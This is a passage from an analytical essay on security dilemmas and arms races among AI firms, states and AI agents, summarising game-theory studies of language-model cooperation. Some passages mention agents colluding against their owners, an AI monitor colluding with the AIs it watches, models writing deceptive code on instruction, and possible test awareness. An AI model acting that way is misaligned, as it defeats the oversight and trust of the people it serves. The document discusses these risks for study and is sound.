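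In the trust dilemma, a player races because it doubts the other. The two answers matched in 76 per cent of the stories, with both sides restraining themselves in 57 per cent and both racing in 19 per cent. When both raced, each was right to expect racing. In the remaining 24 per cent, apart from a few unreadable answers, one side restrained itself and the other raced, which reflects mistaken beliefs. A side chose restraint about 69 per cent of the time. The trust threshold is 67 per cent with the payoffs of the first trust dilemma in this report, so a model that raced was not obviously unreasonable.

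A model can also predict the other player's move correctly but fail to use that prediction when choosing its own. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which requiring models to make the prediction before choosing a move was enough to improve coordination significantly.

In Battle of the Sexes and Coordination, models fail because they choose different options, not because of greed or suspicion. In Battle of the Sexes, two copies of a model often each choose the option that favours them. Mixing different models raised the success rate by 6 points, because a model that kept to its own option was sometimes paired with one that gave way. In Coordination, many models picked whichever option came first. When Cobben and colleagues shuffled the order, success fell by 10.5 points on average, and GPT-4o dropped from 69 to 52 per cent, about what coin flips would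 achieve.

### Promises that cause crashes

Cobben and colleagues then added a few sentences to the stories to imitate institutions such as contracts and mediators, and tested six models on the modified stories. Adding a mediator raised the success rate by 31 points, far more than any other institution did. But in the added text, a respected mediator recommended the socially best action, so the gain may mostly show that models take advice.

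Contracts raised the success rate by only 3 points, partly because they backfired in Chicken. Each side received added text saying that the other had signed a binding contract to hold back. In Chicken, a side that trusts the other to hold back has more reason to race. Because both sides received the same assurance, mutual racing rose from 6 to 38 per cent. A non-binding message with the same content raised it to 26 per cent. Cobben and colleagues also tried a contract that bound both sides and penalised either for breaking it, and they report no backfiring from it.

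*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models with institutions that change the game they are playing. In one of its games, a Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Every model raced when there was no institution. Contracts and mediators were the most effective remedies.

These payoffs explain why. If the players sign a contract under which anyone who races alone pays the other 2, racing alone yields 1 and restraining alone yields 2. Restraint is then better whatever the other player does. A mediator can work without payments. It announces in advance that it will restrain for both players if both delegate their decisions to it, but will race for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than racing, and it yields 2 instead of 1 if the other player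 also delegates.

Repeating the game, the remedy Jervis relied on, worked much less well when partners kept changing.

### The same models in stories and in numbers

Tewolde and colleagues' models always raced, while Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did in the weapons story and others like it. Much of this difference comes from how the researchers presented the game. Cobben and colleagues also gave 14 models the bare payoffs of all 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas, with the options labelled A and B. Claude Opus 4.5's rate of mutual restraint fell from 98 per cent to zero. Eleven other models also scored zero, while GPT-4o scored 29 per cent and Llama 3.3 70B scored 8 per cent.

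Even adding the numbers to the full story reduced success in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken by about 11 points on average. The drop was 15 to 30 points for several models, including the GPT-5 family, and close to zero for some others.

The stories may have revealed a preference for restraint that did not show with the numbers alone. But the stories also include things the numbers leave out, such as public anger, regulators and dead civilians, and a model that takes these seriously may not regard the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The finding means that an owner could turn a cautious agent into a racing one by describing its task as a table of profits.

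Giving models only the payoffs makes some do better and others worse. In the trust dilemma, Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 70 to 90 per cent, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 84 to 22. A model that calculates well can work out that mutual restraint is both stable and best in that game.

### Shared resources and reasoning models

Earlier research put groups of agents in charge of a shared resource. In GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, the resource would run out if the language models took too much. According to *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions.

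Good intentions are not enough because small errors compound. Suppose five fishers share a lake that holds 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever they leave doubles each month, up to 100. They can take 10 tonnes each every month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month there aren't enough fish for everyone. Each fisher took only 2 tonnes a month too much, and they would have stopped if they had been able to calculate the effect.

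Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues studied the reverse problem, in which agents pay into a common fund. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute. The fund grew by 60 per cent and its members shared it equally, so a token contributed to a fund with seven members returned only about 0.23 tokens to the giver. Agents could join a group whose members paid to reward or punish each other. Including 20 tokens for rewards and punishments, each agent would earn 52 tokens a round if everybody contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed.

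| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Agents giving 5 or less | Average earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

In the experiment that this one copied, people contributed 18.3 on average. The last four rows are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that these models cooperate worse. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) reached a similar conclusion. Groups of four in which only some members were the reasoning model o1 still drifted towards lower contributions than groups made up only of GPT-4o.

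o1-mini and GPT-4o differ in more than reasoning, so the table doesn't show that reasoning itself causes selfishness. The o3-mini rows are a cleaner comparison because only the reasoning effort changes, and the average contribution rose with effort. The share of agents who gave almost nothing fell from 7 per cent at low effort to zero at medium, then jumped to 30 per cent at high. The high-effort groups earned less than a group with no contributions would have, probably because their members spent so much punishing one another.

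These models are now old, and the distinction may have faded. The newer models that Tewolde and colleagues tested all raced in one-off games, whether or not they reasoned first. Evidence from repeated games suggests that models tend to cooperate. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found a bias towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and prompt. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) also found that most of its models cooperated more than people did.

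The human players in that last study cooperated 56 per cent of the time with a fixed partner and 29 per cent when partners changed. Qwen cooperated in every round under both conditions, and Phi cooperated more with changing partners (50 per cent) than with a fixed one (28 per cent). People cooperated less with changing partners because a stranger can't repay them later. Most of the models seem not to have taken this into account, so their cooperation looks habitual rather than strategic.

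### Reading each other's code

AI agents might be able to show each other how they will decide, which governments can't do, by sharing their source code. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyzes a game in which each player submits a program instead of a choice, and each program reads the other player's program before it moves.

Suppose both players in the Prisoner's Dilemma above submit the program "restrain if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise race." Each gets 2. A player who submits anything else makes the other program race and gets at most 1. Neither player gains by changing its program, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium even though the players meet only once and no court enforces an agreement.

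Requiring the programs to be identical is a weakness, because two well-meaning programmers whose code differs by a comma would end up racing. In Chicken, this would be a disaster for both. A better program would work out what the other program does, however its author had written it.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models can tell from a program's code how it will play. The researchers collected 239 programs for playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models whether each one would always cooperate over ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time, and 84 per cent when the researchers replaced all the names in the code with gibberish.

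This is probably good enough for some purposes. Suppose each player restrains itself if it judges the other's program to be cooperative, and each judgement is wrong with probability e. With the payoffs above, an honest player gets 2 − e on average, while a cheat, who always races, gets 1 + 2e. Cheating is the better strategy only when e is above a third. At an error rate of 12 per cent, an honest player gets 1.88 and a cheat gets 1.24. But this calculation assumes that cheats don't write code designed to fool the player reading it, which they would have a strong incentive to do.

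Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had copies of the model Kimi K2 write programs to play games against each other, with ten chances to revise them. They told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving anyone, and others to deceive where it helped. The deceivers wrote misleading code but did not do much better than their opponents. In a simulated population where successful types spread, both honest cooperators and deceivers could persist in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a more complicated game about collecting coins, the copies told only to maximise their score took over.

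Real agents are much harder to read than these short programs. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, and a rival who saw them could copy the model. An agent could instead let a short program that both sides can read make its decision, if the other side could be sure that the program was really making it.

### Playing against a near-copy

Two agents might also know that they run on the same model. Some philosophers think this gives each a reason for restraint in the Prisoner's Dilemma, since its copy will probably make the same choice. Others reply that one player's choice doesn't cause the other's, so racing is still better. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and an agent thinks its partner would follow it in switching from racing to restraint with probability s. If the agent accepts the argument for restraint, its expected payoff is 2s from restraint and 1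 from racing, so it should switch if s is above a half.

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100 per cent. Six of them always raced at 0, always restrained themselves at 100, and switched to full restraint between 60 and 80. GPT-5.4 mini raced at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 restrained itself 70 per cent of the time at a similarity of 80 per cent, but raced when the similarity was higher.

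The models mostly justified restraint as the best way to serve their own interests, so similarity could make selfish agents cooperate. But Gemini and Claude models also responded to similarity scores that were random noise. An agent that restrains itself because of a meaningless score is easy to exploit, since a rival only has to claim to be similar. Cooperation was also much harder with more than two players.

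### Racing to commit first

The ability to make binding promises would solve the commitment problem that Fearon blamed for some wars, but Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, pointed out that it could also cause a new kind of failure. He was concerned with agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care whether a rival created their predicament on purpose. Such an agent gives in to anyone who has already made an irrevocable threat, because resisting would only make things worse. Its rivals therefore benefit from making threats first.

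In the game of Chicken from the first section, mutual restraint is worth 4 to each player, racing alone 4.5, giving way 0 and mutual racing −1. A player who visibly commits to racing before the other has decided will get 4.5, since the other prefers 0 to −1. Suppose both hurry to commit, and with probability k both do so before either sees the other's commitment, so both race and get −1. Otherwise, each is equally likely to be first.

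| | The other waits | The other hurries |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 0 |
| Hurry | 4.5 | 2.25 − 3.25k |

If both players hurry to commit first, k is the chance that they end up in the disaster of mutual racing. As long as k is below 69 per cent, each player does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so the contest to commit first is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma. At a k of 50 per cent, both hurry and get an average payoff of 0.6 each, when they could have had 4 each by waiting. If the payoff from mutual racing were much worse, at −20, hurrying against a rival who also hurries would be better than waiting only when k is below 10 per cent. A greater disaster therefore discourages hurrying, but a player who waits is still vulnerable to one who hurries.

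An agent could protect itself by refusing on principle to give in to threats. But this refusal is also a commitment, and two agents that define threats differently could clash over it. Some people expect any sufficiently intelligent AI to find a way out. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a forum post, suggested that an agent could avoid modelling its rival until it had made its own commitment. Since April 2025 the post has carried a note about a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and it now makes the weaker claim that the method might stop a small clash between commitments from escalating.

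Another suggestion is to require a delay before any commitment becomes binding, so that each side can see the other's plans and withdraw its own. This would help agents that want to avoid a collision, but it would give a new advantage to any agent that could secretly bind itself beforehand.

There is little experimental evidence about commitment races. In Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's games, both players submit their programs at the same time, so neither can gain by committing first. The crashes under Cobben and colleagues' contracts show that models will exploit a rival who has promised to hold back. In a direct test, models would learn that a rival had bound itself to race, and would choose when to bind themselves.

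### From text games to deployed agents

Cobben and colleagues asked their models for advice on a single decision with known stakes and two players. The researchers expect their findings to hold for larger groups and unequal players, but not necessarily for repeated games or games with private information. Their results are most relevant to someone who asks a chatbot what to do. They are less relevant to an agent that acts for a company over several months, because it has a history, instructions from its owner and partners it will meet again.

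Showing an agent more past rounds can be enough to change how often it cooperates. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99 per cent of the time when it could see one past round, but 25 per cent when it could see 80. Gemma 3 12B cooperated about 100 per cent of the time at every history length, so a short test would have made the two models look alike.

Agents can also appear cooperative in tests for other reasons. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) warns that if a prompt gives a group's target and the number of rounds, an agent can look cooperative just by dividing one by the other. *Not a Monolith* (2026) notes that when models turn their strategies into code, their dispositions are hard to separate from their programming skill. Cobben and colleagues found signs of test awareness in only 0.3 per cent of the model reasoning they checked, though such awareness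 might not appear in written reasoning.

The scores also go out of date quickly. Providers withdrew Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro before Cobben and colleagues could repeat their runs. The sensitivity to framing is more likely to last, because it appeared in models from several companies. This sensitivity is a reason to test an agent with the instructions its owner will give it, against the agents it will meet.

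Such a test should also check who benefits from the cooperation. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together very well, and agents that can read each other's code could use that ability to collude against their owners as easily as to avoid a race.

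## What the cases share, where they differ, and which remedies fit

In each case so far, actors who share an interest can fail to act on it. The causes differ, so a measure that would end one race might have no effect on another or speed it up.

| | AI firms | United States and China | Nuclear first strike | Software flaws | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt about motives | Present, but firms can race without it | Strong on both sides | Strong in a crisis | Strong, but states can hoard flaws without it | Varies by model and partner |
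| First-mover advantage | A lasting lead in the market | Possibly decisive | Smaller losses than the victim's | Secret access to a rival's systems | Depends on the task |
| Offence and defence look alike | Matters little | Often | Often, as with missile defence | Nearly always | Matters little |
| Detection lag | Until release, unless evaluators are inside | Long and uncertain | Minutes | Possibly years | None in most tests |
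| Commitment problem | Yes, and antitrust law adds to it | Severe | Severe | Severe, because secret flaws are hard to count | Contracts or shared code may solve it |
| Number of actors | A handful | Two, plus their companies | Usually two | Many states and criminals | Two to thousands |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly outsiders | Both countries and the rest of the world | Both countries and the rest of the world | Software users everywhere | Owners and third parties |

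The nuclear case is the clearest trust dilemma, since neither side gains by attacking a peaceful rival. With the payoffs used earlier, hoarding software flaws is a Prisoner's Dilemma when AI is poor at finding them and Chicken when AI is good at it, unless criminals find so many that reporting is the best choice anyway.

The AI race between the United States and China could be a trust dilemma or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is in nobody's interest, which would rule out a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their conclusion depends on estimates of the race's dangers and the value of winning it, which nobody can yet check.

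AI firms can be in different games. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, two firms that can't see each other are in a trust dilemma at a hazard of 1.5 and a Prisoner's Dilemma at 0.9. At 0.3, both prefer to race, so the firms have no dilemma between them and the harm falls mainly on outsiders. AI agents play whichever game their owners put them in.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), who all worked at OpenAI at the time, asked what would lead competing AI companies to keep investing in safety. They assumed that a company compares the average payoff of cooperating, by developing AI responsibly, with that of defecting, by cutting corners. They found five conditions that favour cooperation. The table applies each condition to the trust dilemma and the Prisoner's Dilemma from the first section, changing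 one payoff at a time by one point.

| Condition | What changes | In the trust dilemma (threshold 67%) | In the Prisoner's Dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | The other side seems likelier to restrain | Restraint pays above 67% | No effect |
| Shared upside | Mutual restraint is worth more | Threshold falls to 50% | Becomes a trust dilemma (threshold 80%) |
| Low exposure | Restraining alone costs less | Threshold falls to 50% | Still a Prisoner's Dilemma |
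| Low advantage | Racing alone is worth less | Threshold falls to 50% | Becomes a trust dilemma (threshold 80%) |
| Shared downside | Mutual racing is worth less | Threshold falls to 50% | Still a Prisoner's Dilemma |

In the trust dilemma, all five conditions help. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, only a larger shared upside or a smaller advantage from racing alone changes the game at this size. Making mutual racing much worse turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken, where trust encourages racing. Askell and colleagues mention this exception in a footnote, but it matters a lot in practice, because a government that follows the list without knowing which game it is in could make racing more likely by building trust.

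The conditions also help explain why drug companies, which gain a lot from being first to market, don't usually race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the likeliest reason is that regulators, courts and customers make it expensive to sell unsafe products. These pressures are weaker for AI. Customers can't easily judge whether a model is safe, a disaster could cost more than any company could pay, and a company can move to another country to escape strict rules.

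Nuclear deterrence fits the list well. A force that can survive an attack gives its owner low exposure, and its ability to retaliate leaves an attacker little advantage. The list is less useful when outsiders bear the harm, because it covers only what the players gain and lose. As Askell and colleagues point out, companies in a price war would all like to stop, but customers benefit from the low prices. Whether the public should want companies to cooperate therefore depends on what they would cooperate to do.

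### Taking away one cause at a time

If each side knew the other's motives for certain, most of the fear of a nuclear first strike would disappear, although false alarms would remain. Transparency about motives would also help the United States and China if both would rather hold back together. It would not be enough for the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which can still race even though they know each other's payoffs from the start. Nor would it help two states that hoard software flaws because they benefit from doing so.

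Faster detection removes what an actor gains by cheating before its rival responds. At a hazard of 0.9, immediate detection turns the firms' Prisoner's Dilemma into a trust dilemma, so placing evaluators inside each firm is a good remedy. At a hazard of 0.3, the evaluators would only confirm that both firms were racing. In a nuclear crisis, the main problem is that leaders have too little time, and weapons that can survive an attack allow them to wait.

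Sharing the benefits lowers the first-mover advantage, but it matters who pays. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, a firm's progress raises its own profits at a rate of 2 and lowers its rival's at a rate of 1. Suppose the firm must compensate its rival for the lost business, so its progress is worth only 1 to it and does the rival no harm. At a hazard of 0.9, their theorem then rules out always racing, because a leader at the safety threshold would gain by slowing down even if its rival kept racing.

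If a government compensates the rival and the firm keeps its full gain of 2, racing is worth 0.526 to each firm and pacing 0.5, so both race and neither regrets it. The compensation would end the dilemma between the firms without making anyone else safer.

The same calculation shows why reducing the number of actors is an unreliable remedy. A monopolist whose profits grew at a rate of 2 would also get 0.526 from racing and 0.5 from pacing, so it would race even without competitors.

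If states could tell defensive tools from offensive ones, the software case would change most. A model that could repair flaws but not exploit them would let a state protect itself without greatly alarming its rivals, although it could still give the list of flaws to its own hackers. In the nuclear case, knowing that a submarine-hunting sensor is offensive would not stop it from finding submarines, so their owner would still be afraid. The distinction would matter little to AI firms, since a rival's better product takes customers whatever its purpose.

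Binding promises would help the most. If actors could make them, the risk that somebody might cheat later would no longer be enough to rule out an outcome they all preferred. They would still have to agree on which outcome to pursue, which private information can prevent, and somebody would have to enforce the agreement.

Two American schemes of industry self-regulation suggest that enforcement matters. Askell and colleagues report that people generally consider the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants, more successful than the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. One possible reason is that a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can monitor the nuclear scheme and impose meaningful penalties. Each country could have a similar regulator for AI companies, but no regulator has authority over governments, so proposals for agreements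 between states rely on inspectors, sabotage or chips that enforce the rules.

Even an enforceable agreement between firms helps outsiders only if the firms want to slow down. When both prefer to race, a legal limit on their pace or compulsory insurance could change their decisions before a disaster, but a claim for damages might come too late.

### How reassurance can make a state hoard

Software flaws show how a remedy for the wrong cause can make matters worse. In the earlier game of Chicken, two states each have a 40 per cent chance of finding a given flaw. A state gets −2.40 on average if it alone reports and −3.20 if both keep the flaw.

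A state that thinks its rival is 50 per cent likely to report should report too, because reporting yields −1.20 and keeping the flaw yields −1.36. Inspections meant to remove this doubt can reverse the state's choice. If inspectors confirm that the rival reports everything it finds, the state gets 0 from reporting and 0.48 from keeping the flaw, so it starts to hoard. Keeping the flaw becomes the better choice when the state thinks the rival is more than 62.5 per cent likely to report. If both states receive the same reassurance and act on it at the same time, both end up with −3.20.

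The inspectors did their job, but the states' problem was the temptation to keep software flaws secret. If the average penalty for keeping a flaw secret were above 0.48, a state would report the flaw regardless of what its rival did. Imposing that penalty requires someone who can discover secret flaws, which is hard. Paying software maintainers to find and fix flaws faster would also help, because a secret flaw is worth less if it is likely to be fixed soon.

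The same inspection would have helped in a trust dilemma. So before governments offer reassurance, they need to know what each side would do if it were certain of the other's restraint.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Another way to sort the cases is by whether the actors have the same goals and whether anyone else wants them to cooperate. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of failure among AI agents. Miscoordination happens when agents with the same goal choose actions that don't fit together. Conflict happens when agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would make at least one better off and none worse off. Collusion is cooperation that harms somebody else, such as price-fixing among companies.

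One experiment demonstrated miscoordination with two copies of GPT-3.5 that had to let an emergency vehicle pass. One copy had been trained to move to the right, as American drivers do, and the other to move to the left, following Indian rules. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for two copies without this training. Neither copy was selfish or suspicious, and they only needed to agree on a side.

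Almost all the security dilemmas in the table count as conflict under this scheme, because rivals with partly shared interests end up worse off than they need to be. That category is too broad to guide the choice of remedy, since it includes trust dilemmas, Prisoner's Dilemmas and Chicken. The scheme is more useful for separating security dilemmas from failures that look similar. For example, if two copies of a model choose different data standards for their hospitals, the remedy is a convention, and inspections or penalties would be wasted effort.

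It also draws attention to cooperation that harms others. Hammond and colleagues cite research on German petrol stations, many of which began using price-setting algorithms in 2017. Profit margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations competed. The owners may not have intended this, because an algorithm can learn that high prices pay if its rival also keeps them high. Similarly, two AI firms that took turns developing beyond the safety threshold might both profit while endangering everyone else.

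Two firms that both prefer to race don't fit the scheme well. Their race endangers the public, but they are neither failing to achieve something they both want nor cooperating against the public. The case counts as conflict only if the people who could be harmed are also treated as players.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI gets better at communicating and at understanding other agents. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because a more capable agent can also pursue selfish goals more effectively. They give the example of an assistant that books a table at every restaurant in town so that its owner can choose later. If many people had such an assistant, the restaurants would be fully booked, but many of their tables would be empty.

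### Can AI help rivals to cooperate?

AI might also supply some of the remedies. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) proposed a research field to build AI that helps people, organisations and machines find ways to make one another better off. They thought AI researchers had paid too much attention to games such as chess and Go, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. When citing papers on several interacting agents, machine learning researchers cited work on such games about 10 to 15 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent for economists.

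The agenda has four parts, and Dafoe and colleagues illustrate each with a game that the previous part can't solve:

- Understanding is enough when one player would make the same choice whatever happened and the other only needs to know this.
- Communication helps in the stag hunt, where knowing the payoffs doesn't tell a hunter which equilibrium the others expect.
- Commitment helps in Chicken, where a driver can pretend not to hear what the other says. It also solves the Prisoner's Dilemma if one player can promise to restrain itself if and only if the other does.
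- Institutions, such as laws and courts, make such promises possible or change the payoffs.

Better communication alone can ease a nuclear crisis between two frightened governments. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, diplomatic messages could take more than 12 hours to process, and the two governments afterwards set up a hotline between Moscow and Washington. A faster line would not help with two states that hoard security flaws because they benefit from doing so.

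AI seems most likely to help with **monitoring**. Dafoe and colleagues describe cryptographic methods that let others use private information for one narrow purpose without seeing the rest. With these, a program might check a company's training records against an agreed limit and report to its rivals only whether the company had complied. That would ease the problem METR faced when Anthropic redacted most of its best evidence. AI could also read far more internal documents than METR's six evaluators can.

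But both sides would have to trust the monitor, and each would distrust one that its rival had built. Someone would also have to check that the company had supplied all its records. If the monitor is an advanced AI watching other AIs, it might collude with them. Hammond and colleagues warn that several methods for keeping AI safe already assume that AI systems won't cooperate against their overseers.

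AI-assisted negotiation is a more limited remedy. AI could translate, search through many possible deals and mediate between governments that distrust each other's proposals. This would help where a good agreement exists but nobody has found it, though it would not stop anyone from breaking the agreement later.

Better reasoning can undo cooperation. Suppose two players know that they will play a Prisoner's Dilemma exactly ten times. Each does better by defecting in the tenth round because no later round remains in which the other could punish it. Both expect this, so cooperating in the ninth round won't secure cooperation in the tenth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Dafoe and colleagues note that players who don't reason that far ahead may keep cooperating. Rivals racing towards a decisive capability are partly protected from this breakdown because they don't know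 which round will be the last, but better forecasts could weaken that protection.

Commitment would make the greatest difference, because it could help even in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Dafoe and colleagues point to the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact as a model. U.S. states that join promise their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but the promise takes effect only when enough states have joined.

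AI firms could use the same design. In the earlier example of five firms racing for AGI, each expects −0.4 if all race and −1.52 if it alone leaves. Suppose they could sign an agreement to stop that takes effect only when all five have signed. A firm would lose nothing by signing before the others, and each would get 0 once all had signed. If four signatures were enough, each firm would rather be the one that didn't sign, because it could pursue the prize without competition. Requiring everyone to sign solves that problem but gives every firm a veto, so a single firm that underestimated the danger could block the agreement.

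AI could help write such conditions precisely and check whether the parties had met them. Contracts and mediators already work well between language models in Tewolde and colleagues' simple games, but the researchers guaranteed that the contracts would be enforced. Companies would still need a court or regulator to hold them to their promises, and governments would need something like tamper-proof chips.

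The same tools can also make threats more credible. An agent that can commit to restraint can also commit to attacking unless its demands are met, and Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that research on cooperation may improve coercion as a by-product. Rivals may adopt AI negotiators to gain an advantage, and Hammond and colleagues warn that delegating decisions to such agents could make conflicts faster and larger.

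AI is therefore more likely to help rivals who already want an agreement but can't verify or enforce it than rivals who prefer to race. Even for the first group, restraint will become harder to sustain if AI makes secret progress easier before it makes monitoring more reliable, because the detection lag will grow.
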